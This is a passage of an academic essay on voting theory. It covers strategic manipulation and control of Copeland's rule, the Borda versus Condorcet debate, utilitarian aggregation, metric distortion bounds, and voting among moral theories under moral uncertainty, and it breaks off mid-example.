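Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to Copeland's rule once a tie-break ensures a single winner. Voters may also have reason to lie in order to create a tie. In the three-person example at the start, suppose person 3's true ranking is z-y-x. Option y is then the Condorcet winner. If person 3 reports z-x-y instead, the cycle appears and all three options tie. If a lottery breaks the tie, person 3 gets an equal chance of each option instead of a certain second choice. If the tie-break favours z, person 3 gets their first choice.

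With three candidates, a single voter who prefers y to the Condorcet winner x can at best get y into a tie that includes x. The voter's honest ballot already ranks y above x, so lying cannot stop x from beating y. This means x scores at least 0 and y at most 0. Merlin and Saari likewise conclude that, with three candidates, Copeland's rule reduces the harm described by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

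In the late 1980s, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested another kind of protection: a rule might be open to manipulation in principle, but working out how to do it might take too much computation. For one voter who knows all the other ballots, Copeland's rule offers no such protection. They gave a simple procedure that works:

1. Put the candidate you want to elect first, which fixes that candidate's score.
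2. Fill the next place with any remaining candidate who would not overtake your candidate from there, and continue in the same way.
3. If at some point no candidate fits, no ballot can achieve what you want.

The check in the second step is easy because a candidate's score depends only on which candidates you rank below them, and you will rank every other candidate you have not yet placed below them.

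Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick found that manipulation becomes NP-hard under a variant from chess, which breaks ties by adding up the Copeland scores of the opponents each tied candidate has beaten. A manipulator then has to consider how each contest affects the value of other candidates' victories, so filling the ballot one place at a time no longer works.

### Rigging the election from outside

An organiser can also change who stands or who votes, which theorists call *control*. *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016) describes an example from AD 105, when the Roman Senate had to choose between acquitting, banishing and executing some prisoners. Acquittal, which the senator Pliny the Younger favoured, had the most supporters but no majority. An advocate of harsh punishment withdrew the proposal for execution, its supporters moved to banishment, and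 banishment won. Those who favoured acquittal probably preferred banishment to execution. If so, banishment was the Condorcet winner from the start, and Copeland's rule would have chosen it with or without the withdrawal, because a Condorcet winner remains one when a rival withdraws.

When there is no Condorcet winner, changing the list of candidates can decide the result, as the clones of B did. *Copeland Voting Fully Resists Constructive Control* (Faliszewski, 2007) proves that, under the half-point version of the rule, it is computationally hard to make a chosen candidate win by any standard method of adding, removing or dividing up candidates or voters. This version was the first natural voting system with an easily computed winner proved to have this property. Bribery, where an outsider pays a limited number of voters to change their ballots, is also computationally hard.

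Preventing a candidate p from winning is often much easier than making p win. To stop p by adding candidates, an attacker needs only one rival, r, to overtake p. Each added candidate changes the gap between r and p by a fixed amount, so the attacker can add those that help r most, then try the same with every other rival. To make p win, the attacker must keep p ahead of all its rivals at once, and an added candidate who holds back one rival may help another.

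Even where the hardness results apply, they are weak protection, since an attacker has to solve only one case. If there are ten possible extra candidates, a computer can try all 1,024 combinations. Larger cases may not be safe either, because an attacker can translate many of these problems into logical formulas of the kind that Brandt and colleagues used to study participation. Solving such formulas is the standard example of an NP-hard problem, yet their software solved one with 50 million variables in 50 minutes.

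A voter may be able to manipulate an election by submitting a random ballot, without any computation. Around 2010, Marcus Isaksson, Guy Kindler and Elchanan Mossel proved that this works more often than the hardness results might suggest, for rules that pick a single winner from at least four candidates, treat the candidates alike and are not close to a dictatorship. If every profile is equally likely and a random voter submits a random ballot, the chance that the voter gains shrinks only polynomially as the numbers of voters and candidates grow. Manipulators' ignorance of how others will vote probably protects elections more than computational hardness does. The hardness proofs assume that the manipulator knows every ballot, which nobody does in a large election with a secret vote.

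## What is lost by ignoring the size of majorities and the strength of preferences

Under Copeland's rule, beating a rival by 51 votes to 49 earns the same point as beating it by 100 to 0. Suppose 51 people rank three options A-B-C and 49 rank them B-C-A. A beats both rivals by 51 to 49, so it is the Condorcet winner, with a Copeland score of 2. B beats C unanimously but scores 0, and C scores −2. The Borda score, which counts how many times people rank an option above another, puts B first with 149, ahead of A with 102 and C with 49.

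Which option is better depends on how much each person would benefit from each one, which the rankings leave out. The table adds two possible sets of utilities, numbers that measure this benefit. For now, we assume that one unit means the same for everybody.

| | If the 51 barely prefer A to B | If the 49 barely prefer B to A |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 51 (A-B-C) | A 10, B 9, C 0 | A 10, B 1, C 0 |
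| Each of the 49 (B-C-A) | B 10, C 1, A 0 | B 10, C 9, A 8 |
| Total for A | 510 | 902 |
| Total for B | 949 | 541 |
| Total for C | 49 | 441 |

B is far better in total when the majority is nearly indifferent, and A is far better when the minority is. The ballots are identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only rankings must give the same answer. Copeland's rule picks A and Borda's method picks B, so each picks the far worse option in one of the two cases.

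### The case for Borda's method

With m options, Borda's method gives m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place, and so on down to 0. Llull's electors could have used it without changing their contests, by adding up each candidate's votes instead of counting wins, as Charikar, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond*.

The method's defenders think that ballot positions are evidence of strength of preference. Suppose an observer knows that someone's utilities for x, y and z are 10, 6 and 0, but not which number belongs to which option. The gap between x and y is 10 if the person ranks them x-z-y, but only 4 if the ranking is x-y-z and 6 if it is z-x-y. Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, proves that whenever the observer cannot tell the options apart in advance, the expected gap between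 x and y is larger when z lies between them. The observer can't draw a general conclusion from whether z is above both or below both, since with utilities of 10, 4 and 0 the gap would be larger when z is at the bottom.

Maskin therefore replaces Arrow's independence with *modified independence*. The group's ranking of x and y must stay the same if nobody changes how they rank the two or how many options they place between them. In his example, 45% of voters rank x-z-y and 55% rank y-x-z. Per hundred voters, x has 145 Borda points and y has 110. If the 45% switch to x-y-z, y rises to 155 and overtakes x, although nobody has changed how they rank the two. This violates Arrow's condition but not Maskin's, because z no longer separates x from y for those voters.

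He then proves that Borda's method is the only continuous social welfare function that satisfies modified independence together with these conditions:

- unrestricted domain, from Arrow's list;
- anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness, adapted from May's;
- *ranking consistency*, which requires that if several groups of voters each arrive at the same ranking without ties, its top option also comes first when they vote together.

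The Pareto condition and non-dictatorship follow from the other conditions. Continuity means that if x ranks at least as high as y in a series of profiles that get ever closer to a final profile, x also ranks at least as high as y in that final profile.

A small case contains much of the proof. Suppose every voter has one of the orderings x-y-z, z-x-y and y-z-x. If a third of the voters hold each, x and y must tie, because a rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike could place x above y only if it also placed y above z and z above x, which no ordering can do. So two voters who place x just above y balance one voter who places y above x with z in between. Under modified independence, the way supporters of x divide between x-y-z and z-x-y does not affect how x and y are ranked. By positive responsiveness, x ranks above y if its supporters make up more than two thirds of the voters,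 and below y if they make up less. Borda scores give the same result, since each supporter of x adds one point to its lead over y and each supporter of y subtracts two.

This exchange rate, in which one two-place preference cancels two one-place preferences, is a comparison between people. Maskin notes that none of his conditions refers to such comparisons, which emerge only when the conditions are combined. That seems a weak basis for the exchange rate, because his argument about expected gaps concerned a single person.

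Copeland's rule violates modified independence. In the original three-person cycle, all three options tie. If person 1 switches from x-y-z to z-x-y, z wins both its contests and x ranks above y, even though x is still immediately above y on that person's ballot and the other ballots are unchanged. Maskin writes that virtually every rule in the literature meets his other conditions, but Copeland's rule also fails continuity. The scores stay the same as a majority shrinks from 51% to 50.1%, but at exactly 50% the winner loses a point.

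The theorem needs all its premises. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs rules for three options that are far from Borda's and yet satisfy modified independence, anonymity, neutrality, Pareto and positive responsiveness. Ranking consistency excludes these rules, though it is a mild condition, much weaker than reinforcement, and Maskin lists Copeland's rule among the many that satisfy it. Maskin's proof also assumes a continuum of voters, but *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite electorates by requiring that a small change in voters' preferences not have too large an effect.

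A critic can instead question the choice of modified independence. In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) weaken Arrow's condition differently and arrive at Split Cycle, which picks A in the opening example, so giving up Arrow's independence does not by itself favour Borda.

### How a losing option can decide a Borda election

If C were not on the ballot, A would beat B by 51 to 49 under Borda's method too. Adding C gives B another 100 points, because all 100 people rank B above C, but gives A only 51 more, so B wins by 149 to 102.

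B and C are also clones, and nominating clones can be an easy way to win a Borda election. Suppose 90 people prefer A to B and ten prefer B to A. B's party nominates nine inferior variants of B, which everyone ranks just below the original. A now has 90 × 10 = 900 points and B has 90 × 9 + 10 × 10 = 910, so B wins even though 90 of the 100 voters prefer A. Copeland's rule would still elect A, the Condorcet winner.

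Modified independence excludes vote-splitting, but the variants of B take no first places from any candidate, and they help B. Maskin's observer would infer that the ten people who place nine options between B and A probably care a great deal about the difference. That is reasonable if nobody chose the options to affect the vote, but if a party nominated them to fill that gap, they are very weak evidence of how anyone feels.

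### The majoritarian reply

A majoritarian can admit that some people care more than others and still deny that this should affect an election. If A and B were the only options, few would object to A winning by 51 to 49. If a third option, C, is added, it is hard to explain to the 51 why their opinions about C should make A lose to B. Maskin acknowledges the view that strength of preference has no place in political elections, but answers that it is central to welfare economics, where the options are policies.

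Nitzan and Nitzan, in *Balancing Democracy*, try to compare what each side gives up. When majority rule and Borda's method disagree about a pair of options, they calculate two costs:

- The cost of majority rule is the Borda winner's lead in points, as a fraction of its points.
- The cost of Borda's method is the majority's lead in votes, as a fraction of its votes.

In the opening example, the loss from choosing A is (149 − 102)/149, or 32%, while the loss from choosing B is (51 − 49)/51, or 4%. On this measure, Borda's method is right to choose B despite the narrow majority for A.

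Such cases are less typical than the reverse. Nitzan and Nitzan simulated 100,000 elections in which voters prefer nearby candidates. Borda's method had a higher average cost than majority rule for every combination of voter and candidate numbers they report. The ratio ranged from 1.1 with three candidates and 51 voters to 3.1 with ten candidates and three voters. The two methods ranked only 2% to 10% of pairs differently.

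These numbers make the comparison look more persuasive than it is, because nothing shows that losing 10% of a lead in points is as bad as losing 10% of a lead in votes. Plurality voting also does better than majority rule on the same calculation. In this second comparison, first places are the only evidence of strong preference, so a voter's second choice counts for no more than their last. Condorcet and Borda both attacked plurality voting, so few of their followers would accept a measure that favours it.

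### Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities

If a group knew people's utilities, it wouldn't have to guess at them from rankings. Sen's extension of Arrow's framework makes room for this information, and the economist John Harsanyi had already given an argument in 1955 for combining it by addition. His theorem concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to options, and has three premises:

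- **Individual rationality.** Each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. This means that one can assign utilities to the options so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility.
- **Social rationality.** Society's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- **Pareto indifference.** If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

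It follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, W = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ, apart from a constant that does not affect the ranking. Stronger versions of the Pareto condition ensure that the weights can be positive.

To see why the premises lead to addition, suppose x gives Ann a utility of 1 and Bob 0, y gives Ann 0 and Bob 1, and z gives each of them ½. A coin toss between x and y also gives each an average of ½, so both are indifferent between the toss and z. Society must then be indifferent too, so the social utility of z is halfway between those of x and y. Any weighted sum has this property. With equal weights, all three options have a social utility of 1.

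The economist Peter Diamond challenged the premise about society's rationality in 1967. Society may be indifferent between giving an indivisible good to Ann and giving it to Bob. Under this premise, it must then be indifferent between giving the good to Ann and tossing a coin for it. Many people think the toss is better because it gives Bob a fair chance. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that Ann and Bob also care about being treated fairly, but then the outcomes have to include how each person came to get the good.

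Another objection is that Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose between risks. Maskin doubts that this has much moral relevance when the options involve no uncertainty. For example, two people may want a job equally badly even though one is more willing to gamble for it.

The theorem also leaves the weights open, so someone has to decide how one person's unit of utility compares with another's. A common proposal is to give everyone's worst option 0 and their best option 1. When the 49 barely prefer B, their utilities of 10, 9 and 8 become 1, ½ and 0, and the 51 now give A 1 and B 0.1. A's total is 51 and B's is 54.1, which reverses the original result. The proposal assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, which is not true in this example.

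Even with an agreed scale, a group would have to learn each person's numbers. Maskin points out that offering someone a choice between x and y can test which they prefer, but there is no similar test of how strongly they prefer it, except through attitudes to risk. People also have a reason to exaggerate, even when there are only two options. If the 49 claimed that A was worth 0 to them instead of 8, A's total would fall from 902 to 510, and B would win with 541.

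### The sum, the product and the worst-off

People who agree on everyone's utilities may still disagree about how to combine them. The utilitarian sum has two prominent rivals, maximin and *Nash welfare*. The latter multiplies utilities together, as John Nash did in 1950 in his theory of bargaining, where each utility is a gain over what the person would get without an agreement. With two people, the three methods can all choose differently:

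| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 12 | 1 | **13** | 12 | 1 |
| y | 8 | 3 | 11 | **24** | 3 |
| z | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 | **4** |

The sum doesn't depend on who gets a benefit, so it ranks x higher, although x leaves person 2 with almost nothing. Maximin ranks any gain to person 2, however small, above any loss to person 1, as long as person 2 remains worse off. The product depends on proportional changes. Moving from x to y triples person 2's utility and reduces person 1's by a third, so the product doubles.

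The product doesn't require a common unit. If person 2's utilities were ten times as large, every product would be ten times as large and y would still win. But the product does require a meaningful zero. Adding 10 to all of person 2's utilities raises the products to 132, 104 and 70, so x wins. The sum has the opposite weakness. Changing somebody's unit can change the winner, but moving their zero can't, because it adds the same amount to every total.

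Harsanyi's premises rule out both rivals. In the coin-toss example, z has a product of ¼ and a lowest utility of ½, while x and y score 0 on both measures, so z is not halfway between them. Someone who favours either rival must reject a premise, most naturally social rationality, since both rivals, like Diamond, give weight to how benefits are distributed.

### How bad a winner can be

The *distortion* of a rule measures how much welfare a group might lose by relying on rankings alone. It is the worst-case ratio between the welfare of the best option and the welfare of the option the rule picks, over all utilities that fit the ballots. When the 51 barely prefer A, Copeland's rule picks an option with a total welfare of 510 instead of 949, a ratio of 1.86. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala, 2017) states explicitly that this approach assumes welfare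 can be compared between people.

Without further assumptions, the ratio has no upper limit, because the 51 might get almost nothing from any option. Assuming that each person's utilities add up to 1 limits the ratio for some rules, but not for Copeland's. In Miller's earlier example, the Condorcet winner v is nobody's favourite, so it provides almost no welfare if each voter cares almost exclusively about their favourite. According to Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Borda's method also has unlimited distortion in this model, while plurality's grows with the square of the number of options, the slowest growth possible for any non-random rule.

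*Metric distortion* instead assumes that voters and options are points in some space, that voters rank nearer options higher, and that the distance between a voter and an option measures how bad that option is for the voter. The rule can't use the distances, but they must obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

This is enough to limit the harm a majority can do. Suppose at least half of n voters prefer a to b, and the distance between a and b is d. Each of those voters is at least d/2 from b, so the total distance from all voters to b is at least nd/4. Choosing a instead adds at most d for each of the other voters, or nd/2 altogether, which is at most twice the total distance to b. The total distance to a is therefore at most three times the total distance to b. Since a Condorcet winner beats every other option by a majority, its total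 distance is at most three times that of the best option.

No deterministic rule, meaning one that doesn't choose at random, can guarantee a distortion below 3. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) illustrates this with an example like this one. Suppose a and b are two miles apart, and half the voters rank a first while half rank b first. If the rule picks a, b's supporters may live at b and a's supporters midway between the two. Voters then live an average of 1.5 miles from a but only 0.5 miles from b, a ratio of 3. If the rule picks b, a's supporters may live at a and b's supporters midway, which gives the same ratio.

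A Copeland winner may lose to the best option, but it then beats or ties a third option that beats or ties the best one. An option that beats or ties another has at most three times the other's total distance from voters, so applying this limit twice gives a limit of 9. In 2015, Elliot Anshelevich and colleagues used the distances more carefully and got 5. *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020) presents a deterministic rule that achieves 3 by using full rankings.

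The difference between 5 and 3 is not entirely due to ignoring margins. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, report the results that make it possible to separate the causes:

| What the rule knows | Best deterministic rule | Best random rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who wins each contest | 5 | 4 |
| The margins as well | Between 3.1828 and 3.8284 | 3 |
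| Everyone's full ranking | 3 | Between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

Copeland's rule is therefore as good as any deterministic rule that ignores margins. Knowing the margins lowers the limit by between 1.17 and 1.82, but only if the rule uses them well. Ranked pairs and Schulze's method both use margins, yet Goel and colleagues proved that each has a distortion of at least 5. To show that no deterministic rule using only margins can guarantee a distortion of 3, Lin and Wang constructed an election with 17 candidates. For each candidate, they found rankings and distances that make its total distance from the voters at least 3.1828 times the best candidate's. The margins are the same in all 17 cases, so such a rule picks the same candidate every time, including in the case where that candidate does this badly.

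Borda's method does much worse in this model. In the election with nine variants of B, suppose A and B are two miles apart, the 90 people live at A, the ten live midway between A and B, and all the variants are at B. The voters' distances to the winner add up to ten miles if A wins and 190 miles if B wins. Borda's method picks B, which makes the total distance 19 times what it would be with A.

Copeland's limit of 5 also applies to the worst-off person. Goel and colleagues compared options by the sum of the k largest individual costs, which is the worst-off person's cost when k = 1 and the total cost when k = n. They proved that a Copeland winner is within a factor of 5 of the best option for every k at once, so the guarantee holds whether options are judged by the utilitarian sum or by maximin.

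All these limits depend on the geometry. If two options are far apart, no voter can be close to both, so no voter can be almost fully satisfied with both. This assumption may be reasonable for the location of a hospital, but it is doubtful for a policy that matters enormously to a few people and hardly at all to everyone else.

### When voters make mistakes

Alipour and Goyal do without geometry. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people sometimes rank options in the wrong order, most often when they hardly care. A voter with utilities u(x) and u(y) ranks x above y with probability

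1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))),

where a larger β means fewer mistakes. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is also common in training AI systems on people's comparisons. With β = 5, someone whose utilities differ by 0.1 ranks the better option higher 62% of the time, and someone whose utilities differ by 1 does so more than 99% of the time.

The size of a majority now contains information about strength of preference. Consider an example that uses the utilities in the opening table divided by ten, with groups of 51% and 49% of a very large electorate and β = 5. If the 51% barely prefer A, many of them rank B higher by mistake, and A gets only 32% of the vote against B. If the 49% barely prefer B, A gets 64%. Copeland's rule picks the better option in both cases.

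In a very large electorate, the distortion of Copeland's rule is at most

β(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

however many options there are. This is about 2.2 for β = 1, 5.1 for β = 5 and 10 for β = 10. Borda's method has the same upper limit, and a maximal lottery has half of it. Plurality voting can still do very badly, because similar options split the vote. With β = 5 and 100 options, its distortion can be about 49.

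The proof for Copeland's rule again uses the intermediate option between the winner and the best option. Alipour and Goyal also show that the limit is nearly exact for large β, so the guarantee gets worse as voters become more accurate and disappears if they never make mistakes. The guarantee also requires all voters to have the same β. In this model, a party loyalist who sees little difference between two candidates but always ranks the party's own candidate higher would look like someone with a lot at stake.

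## Voting among moral theories when one person is unsure which is right

Someone who decides alone can still have several rankings to combine. She may think one moral theory is probably right without being certain, and other theories may rank her options differently. Philosophers call this *moral uncertainty*, and call her degree of belief in a theory her *credence* in it.

One popular answer is to treat moral uncertainty the way we usually treat uncertainty about facts. Each theory gives every option a number, its *choiceworthiness*, for how strong the reasons in its favour are. The person multiplies each number by her credence in the theory, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends this rule wherever such numbers exist. The rule resembles the weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem, but it uses credences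 as the weights, which the theorem does not specify.

Some theories rank options without saying how much better one is than another. As MacAskill and his co-authors read Kant, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. Other theories assign numbers but have no common unit. Prioritarianism, for example, is like utilitarianism but gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Suppose a drug would give a dying person nine more years, and a utilitarian values a life at its length in years while a prioritarian values it at the square root of that length. For a 16-year-old, the drug is worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian. For a 64-year-old, it is worth 9 to the utilitarian and about 0.54 to the prioritarian. If we match the two scales on the value of saving a life,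 one prioritarian unit therefore equals 9 utilitarian units for the 16-year-old and more than 16 for the 64-year-old.

Marginal Revolution's *The difficulty of cross-theoretical aggregation* (2015) calls this problem tougher than Arrow's, because rival theories have no common "points" to add up.

### Credences as votes

Voters have no common scale either, and elections still produce results. In 2016 William MacAskill proposed treating moral theories as voters, each with a weight equal to the person's credence in it. Suppose she has these credences:

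- 40% in a theory that ranks her options x-y-z
- 35% in a theory that ranks them y-z-x
- 25% in a theory that ranks them z-x-y

Option x beats y by 65% to 35%, y beats z by 75% to 25%, and z beats x by 60% to 40%. The weighted contests form a cycle, so under Copeland's rule all three options score 0. A credence-weighted Borda score multiplies the number of options a theory ranks below x by the credence in that theory, and adds up the results:

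- x: 0.40 × 2 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.05
- y: 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.10
- z: 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.85

The weighted Borda rule, which MacAskill favours, therefore picks y. Most of the other rules pick x. It ranks first on the theory with the most credence and is the option most likely to be best. Minimax and ranked pairs also pick x because its only defeat is the narrowest of the three.

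This result is awkward for defenders of the Borda rule. *Moral Uncertainty* discusses a manager who has 40% credence in one ranking of three job applicants and 30% in each of two others. The three rankings again form a cycle, so each applicant comes first, second and last exactly once. The book concludes from this that the ranking with the most credence should win, and the Borda rule gives the same result. By the same reasoning x should win here, but the Borda rule picks y, because the credence in y-z-x is above one third. Someone who trusts the intuition about the job applicants has to explain why it doesn't apply when the other two credences are unequal.

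### Following the favourite

MacAskill and his co-authors argue against two simpler rules, which are to follow the theory with the most credence and to choose the option most likely to be right. Their example is Julia, a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and several people will die.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 35% | convict, retrial, acquit |
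| Common-sense morality | 34% | retrial, acquit, convict |
| A deontological theory | 31% | acquit, retrial, convict |

Under both simple methods, Julia should convict, even though 65% of her credence is in theories that rank conviction last. She is certain that a retrial is at least second best. Copeland's rule selects the retrial, which beats conviction by 65% to 35% of her credence and acquittal by 69% to 31%. The Borda rule also selects the retrial.

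Copeland's rule and the Borda rule give different results if Julia becomes more confident in utilitarianism. Once a theory without ties has more than half the credence, the option it prefers wins every pairwise contest, so Copeland's rule reproduces its ranking. At 51% credence in utilitarianism, Julia would have to convict under Copeland's rule. The Borda rule would still choose the retrial until her credence passed about 60%, if her credences in the other two theories stayed in the same proportion. Anyone who rejects the favourite-theory approach because of this case should therefore also doubt every Condorcet-consistent rule, since all of them make a majority theory's first choice the winner.

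Following the favourite theory also requires deciding what counts as a single theory. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone with 10% credence in egoism and 9% in each of ten versions of utilitarianism. Egoism is then the favourite, so the person follows it even when all ten versions agree that the egoist option is wrong. Weighted voting avoids this, because ten theories with the same ranking count as much as one theory with their combined credence.

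In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) thinks this objection is weaker than it looks. He would count two versions as one theory if the person is certain never to face a choice where the versions recommend different options. The ten versions still count separately if they might conflict in some future choice. But a critic who insists that they belong together must have some principle for grouping theories, and Gustafsson replies that the favourite-theory approach could then use that principle.

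### When more credence makes things worse

MacAskill's main argument against Condorcet-consistent rules is that they violate *Updating Consistency*. This condition requires that raising one's credence in a theory, while keeping the credences in the other theories in the same proportions, never makes the result worse according to that theory. He gives this as the key reason for preferring the Borda rule in *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*.

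*Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of a military commander who has four options and is unsure which of five moral theories is right. One theory ranks the options C-D-B-A, from best to worst, and new arguments raise her credence in it from 1/16 to 1/4. Under Minimax, the winner then changes from D to B, which that theory ranks lower. Under Copeland's rule, the result in this example changes from a tie between A and B to a tie between A and D, an improvement according to that theory because it ranks D above B.

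A different set of theories does catch Copeland's rule. Here the credence in the last theory doubles:

| Ranking | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| A-D-B-C | 9% | 8% |
| C-A-D-B | 36% | 32% |
| B-C-D-A | 45% | 40% |
| A-C-D-B | 10% | 20% |

Initially, A and C tie for first place with a score of 1 each. A beats B and D but loses to C, while C beats A and D but loses to B by 46% to 54%. After the evidence for a theory that ranks A first gets stronger, C beats B by 52% to 48%. C is then the Condorcet winner and wins alone, so the stronger evidence has made A lose its share of first place.

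This is a failure of participation, because raising the credence in a theory affects the contests in the same way as adding voters who share its ranking. Moulin's theorem therefore applies here too, and other Condorcet-consistent rules are affected as well as Copeland's. Scoring rules do not have this problem. MacAskill and his co-authors single out the Borda rule among them by adding a condition called *Cancellation*, which requires all options to tie if, in every pair, each option is equally likely to be the better one.

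They call violations of Updating Consistency perverse, since only rankings and credences should matter. But it is less clear that anything goes wrong in the four-theory example. Before the change, C already beat A by 81% to 19%. The new evidence also supported C over B, which removed the one defeat that had kept C level with A. Someone who finds majority contests convincing could say the original tie was the odd result.

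The formal definition is even stricter, because it covers every pair of options and not just the winner. Suppose the person in the x, y and z example began with credences of 52%, 45.5% and 2.5%. Copeland's rule would then rank the options x-y-z. If her credence in the z-x-y theory rises from 2.5% to 25%, the result is the three-way tie. This violates Updating Consistency, because the z-x-y theory ranks x above y, and x is now only tied with y. Yet that theory's first choice has moved from last place to joint first, so it is hard to call the outcome worse by the theory's standards.

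The philosopher Christian Tarsney suggested in 2019 that the person may choose any option that no other option covers. One option covers another if it beats that option and every option that option beats. In the four-theory example, this rule permits A, B and C before the change and only C afterwards. The theory that gained credence ranks C second and B last, so the change is not clearly bad by its standards. However, the rule often leaves the decision open, as in the x, y and z example, where it permits all three options.

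### How many options are there?

The Borda rule has a version of the clone problem. In a case that *Moral Uncertainty* credits to the philosopher Graham Oddie, Sophie sees a runaway train heading for five people. She can do nothing, flick a switch that sends the train towards one person, or push a large man in front of it. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks switching first, pushing second and doing nothing last. She has 30% credence in each of two Kantian theories, which both rank doing nothing first. One then ranks switching above pushing, and the other ranks them equal.

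If an option's Borda score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, the weighted scores are 0.5 for switching, 0.4 for doing nothing and −0.9 for pushing, so Sophie should switch under the Borda rule. But if she can flick the switch either left or right, and these count as two options, doing nothing rises to 0.6 while each way of switching stays at 0.5, so she should do nothing. Under Copeland's rule, she should do nothing in both cases, because doing nothing beats every alternative by 60% to 40%.

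MacAskill and his co-authors reply that every option should have a size, with the sizes adding up to 1. An option's Borda score on a theory is then the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it. If switching has a size of one third, the different ways of flicking the switch share that third. Dividing the option then no longer changes any score, so switching wins again.

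This solves the problem of splitting but requires us to decide how large each option is. Switching wins only if pushing the man has a size of more than 2/7. With sizes of ½ for switching and ¼ for each of the others, doing nothing wins. So Sophie's choice between switching and doing nothing depends on the size of a third option that no theory ranks above switching. Tarsney objects that there may be no natural way to assign sizes without letting irrelevant facts about the situation affect the result. This seems to me the most serious difficulty for the Borda rule in this setting, because a person can list her options in many ways and has no neutral list to start from.

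Removing an option can also change the result. In the first example, the Borda rule chooses y over x, but if z becomes unavailable, x wins by 65% to 35%. MacAskill and his co-authors considered preventing such reversals by scoring each option against every conceivable option. They tentatively decided against it, partly because nobody could work out the scores.

### Arrow's conditions without people

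Arrow's theorem still applies when the voters are moral theories instead of people. For any fixed set of credences, a method that satisfies Arrow's other conditions lets one theory dictate the result, though the theorem does not ensure that this is the theory with the most credence. The favourite-theory approach is one such method.

Arrow's conditions need a new defence when the voters are moral theories. Susan Hurley's objection to unrestricted domain concerned moral criteria, so it applies to them too. Non-dictatorship is also less obvious, because a person with 99% credence in one theory might reasonably follow it on nearly every question, whereas nobody would give a citizen that much power for probably being right.

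Anonymity fails as soon as credences differ, because swapping the rankings of a theory with 40% credence and one with 25% can change the result. One can instead require that the result depend only on the total credence behind each ranking. But May's theorem owed much of its appeal to the idea that people deserve an equal say, and, as *Moral Uncertainty* puts it, "one cannot be unfair to a theory". The book still argues for giving equally credible theories equal influence when their scales are incomparable, but to avoid biasing the method towards any theory in advance, not to protect anyone's rights.

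Strategic voting is not a concern here, because the person knows how each theory ranks her options and a theory cannot misreport its ranking. This removes one of the better arguments for independence and one of the usual reasons for preferring Condorcet methods.

Replacing voting with expected choiceworthiness may not avoid impossibility results either. Côté (2023) argues in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* that, on very minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is, expected choiceworthiness is undefined and every method for deciding under moral uncertainty has pathological results.

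### Rankings that leave out too much

*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* questions whether anyone should take purely ordinal theories seriously. An ordinal theory can rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving it $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it cannot express that giving $4,999 is only slightly worse than giving $5,000 while bombing a school is vastly worse than either. The paper also argues that Borda scores attribute commitments to an ordinal theory that it doesn't have, because they treat each step down its ranking as equally large. It proposes representing vague theories with ranges of numbers, though these ranges would rule out very little for a purely ordinal theory.

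Voting rules have the opposite fault when theories do supply numbers. *Moral Uncertainty* gives this example, with 50% credence in each theory:

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 90 |
| C | 0 | 100 |

The theories rank the options in opposite orders, so all three tie under both the Borda rule and Copeland's rule. Yet B is nearly as good as the best option on either theory. For such cases the authors recommend *variance voting*, which rescales each theory's numbers to have the same variance, a measure of spread, before adding them up. Here that means dividing the second column by ten, and B wins with 18 points to 10 for each of the others.

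A person may give some credence to moral theories of several kinds. Tarsney notes in *Vive la Différence?* that some theories only sort options into permissible and impermissible, while others use infinite values or several dimensions. One can add structure to the simpler theories, remove structure from the richer ones, or combine theories in stages. He finds serious drawbacks in all three approaches but tentatively prefers working in stages.

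### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that moral theories might be combined through bargaining instead of just through their rankings, and he developed the idea with Toby Ord. In a *moral parliament*, each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates trade votes on different issues and propose compromises before voting.

Newberry and Ord prefer a voting method that gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a small group of delegates representing one theory could then win, so the other delegates have a reason to offer them concessions. To avoid choosing an option with little support, Newberry and Ord add a trick that would not work for long in a real parliament. The delegates negotiate believing that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins.

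Their example is Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has these credences:

- 40% in a theory that counts only human welfare and favours the pie
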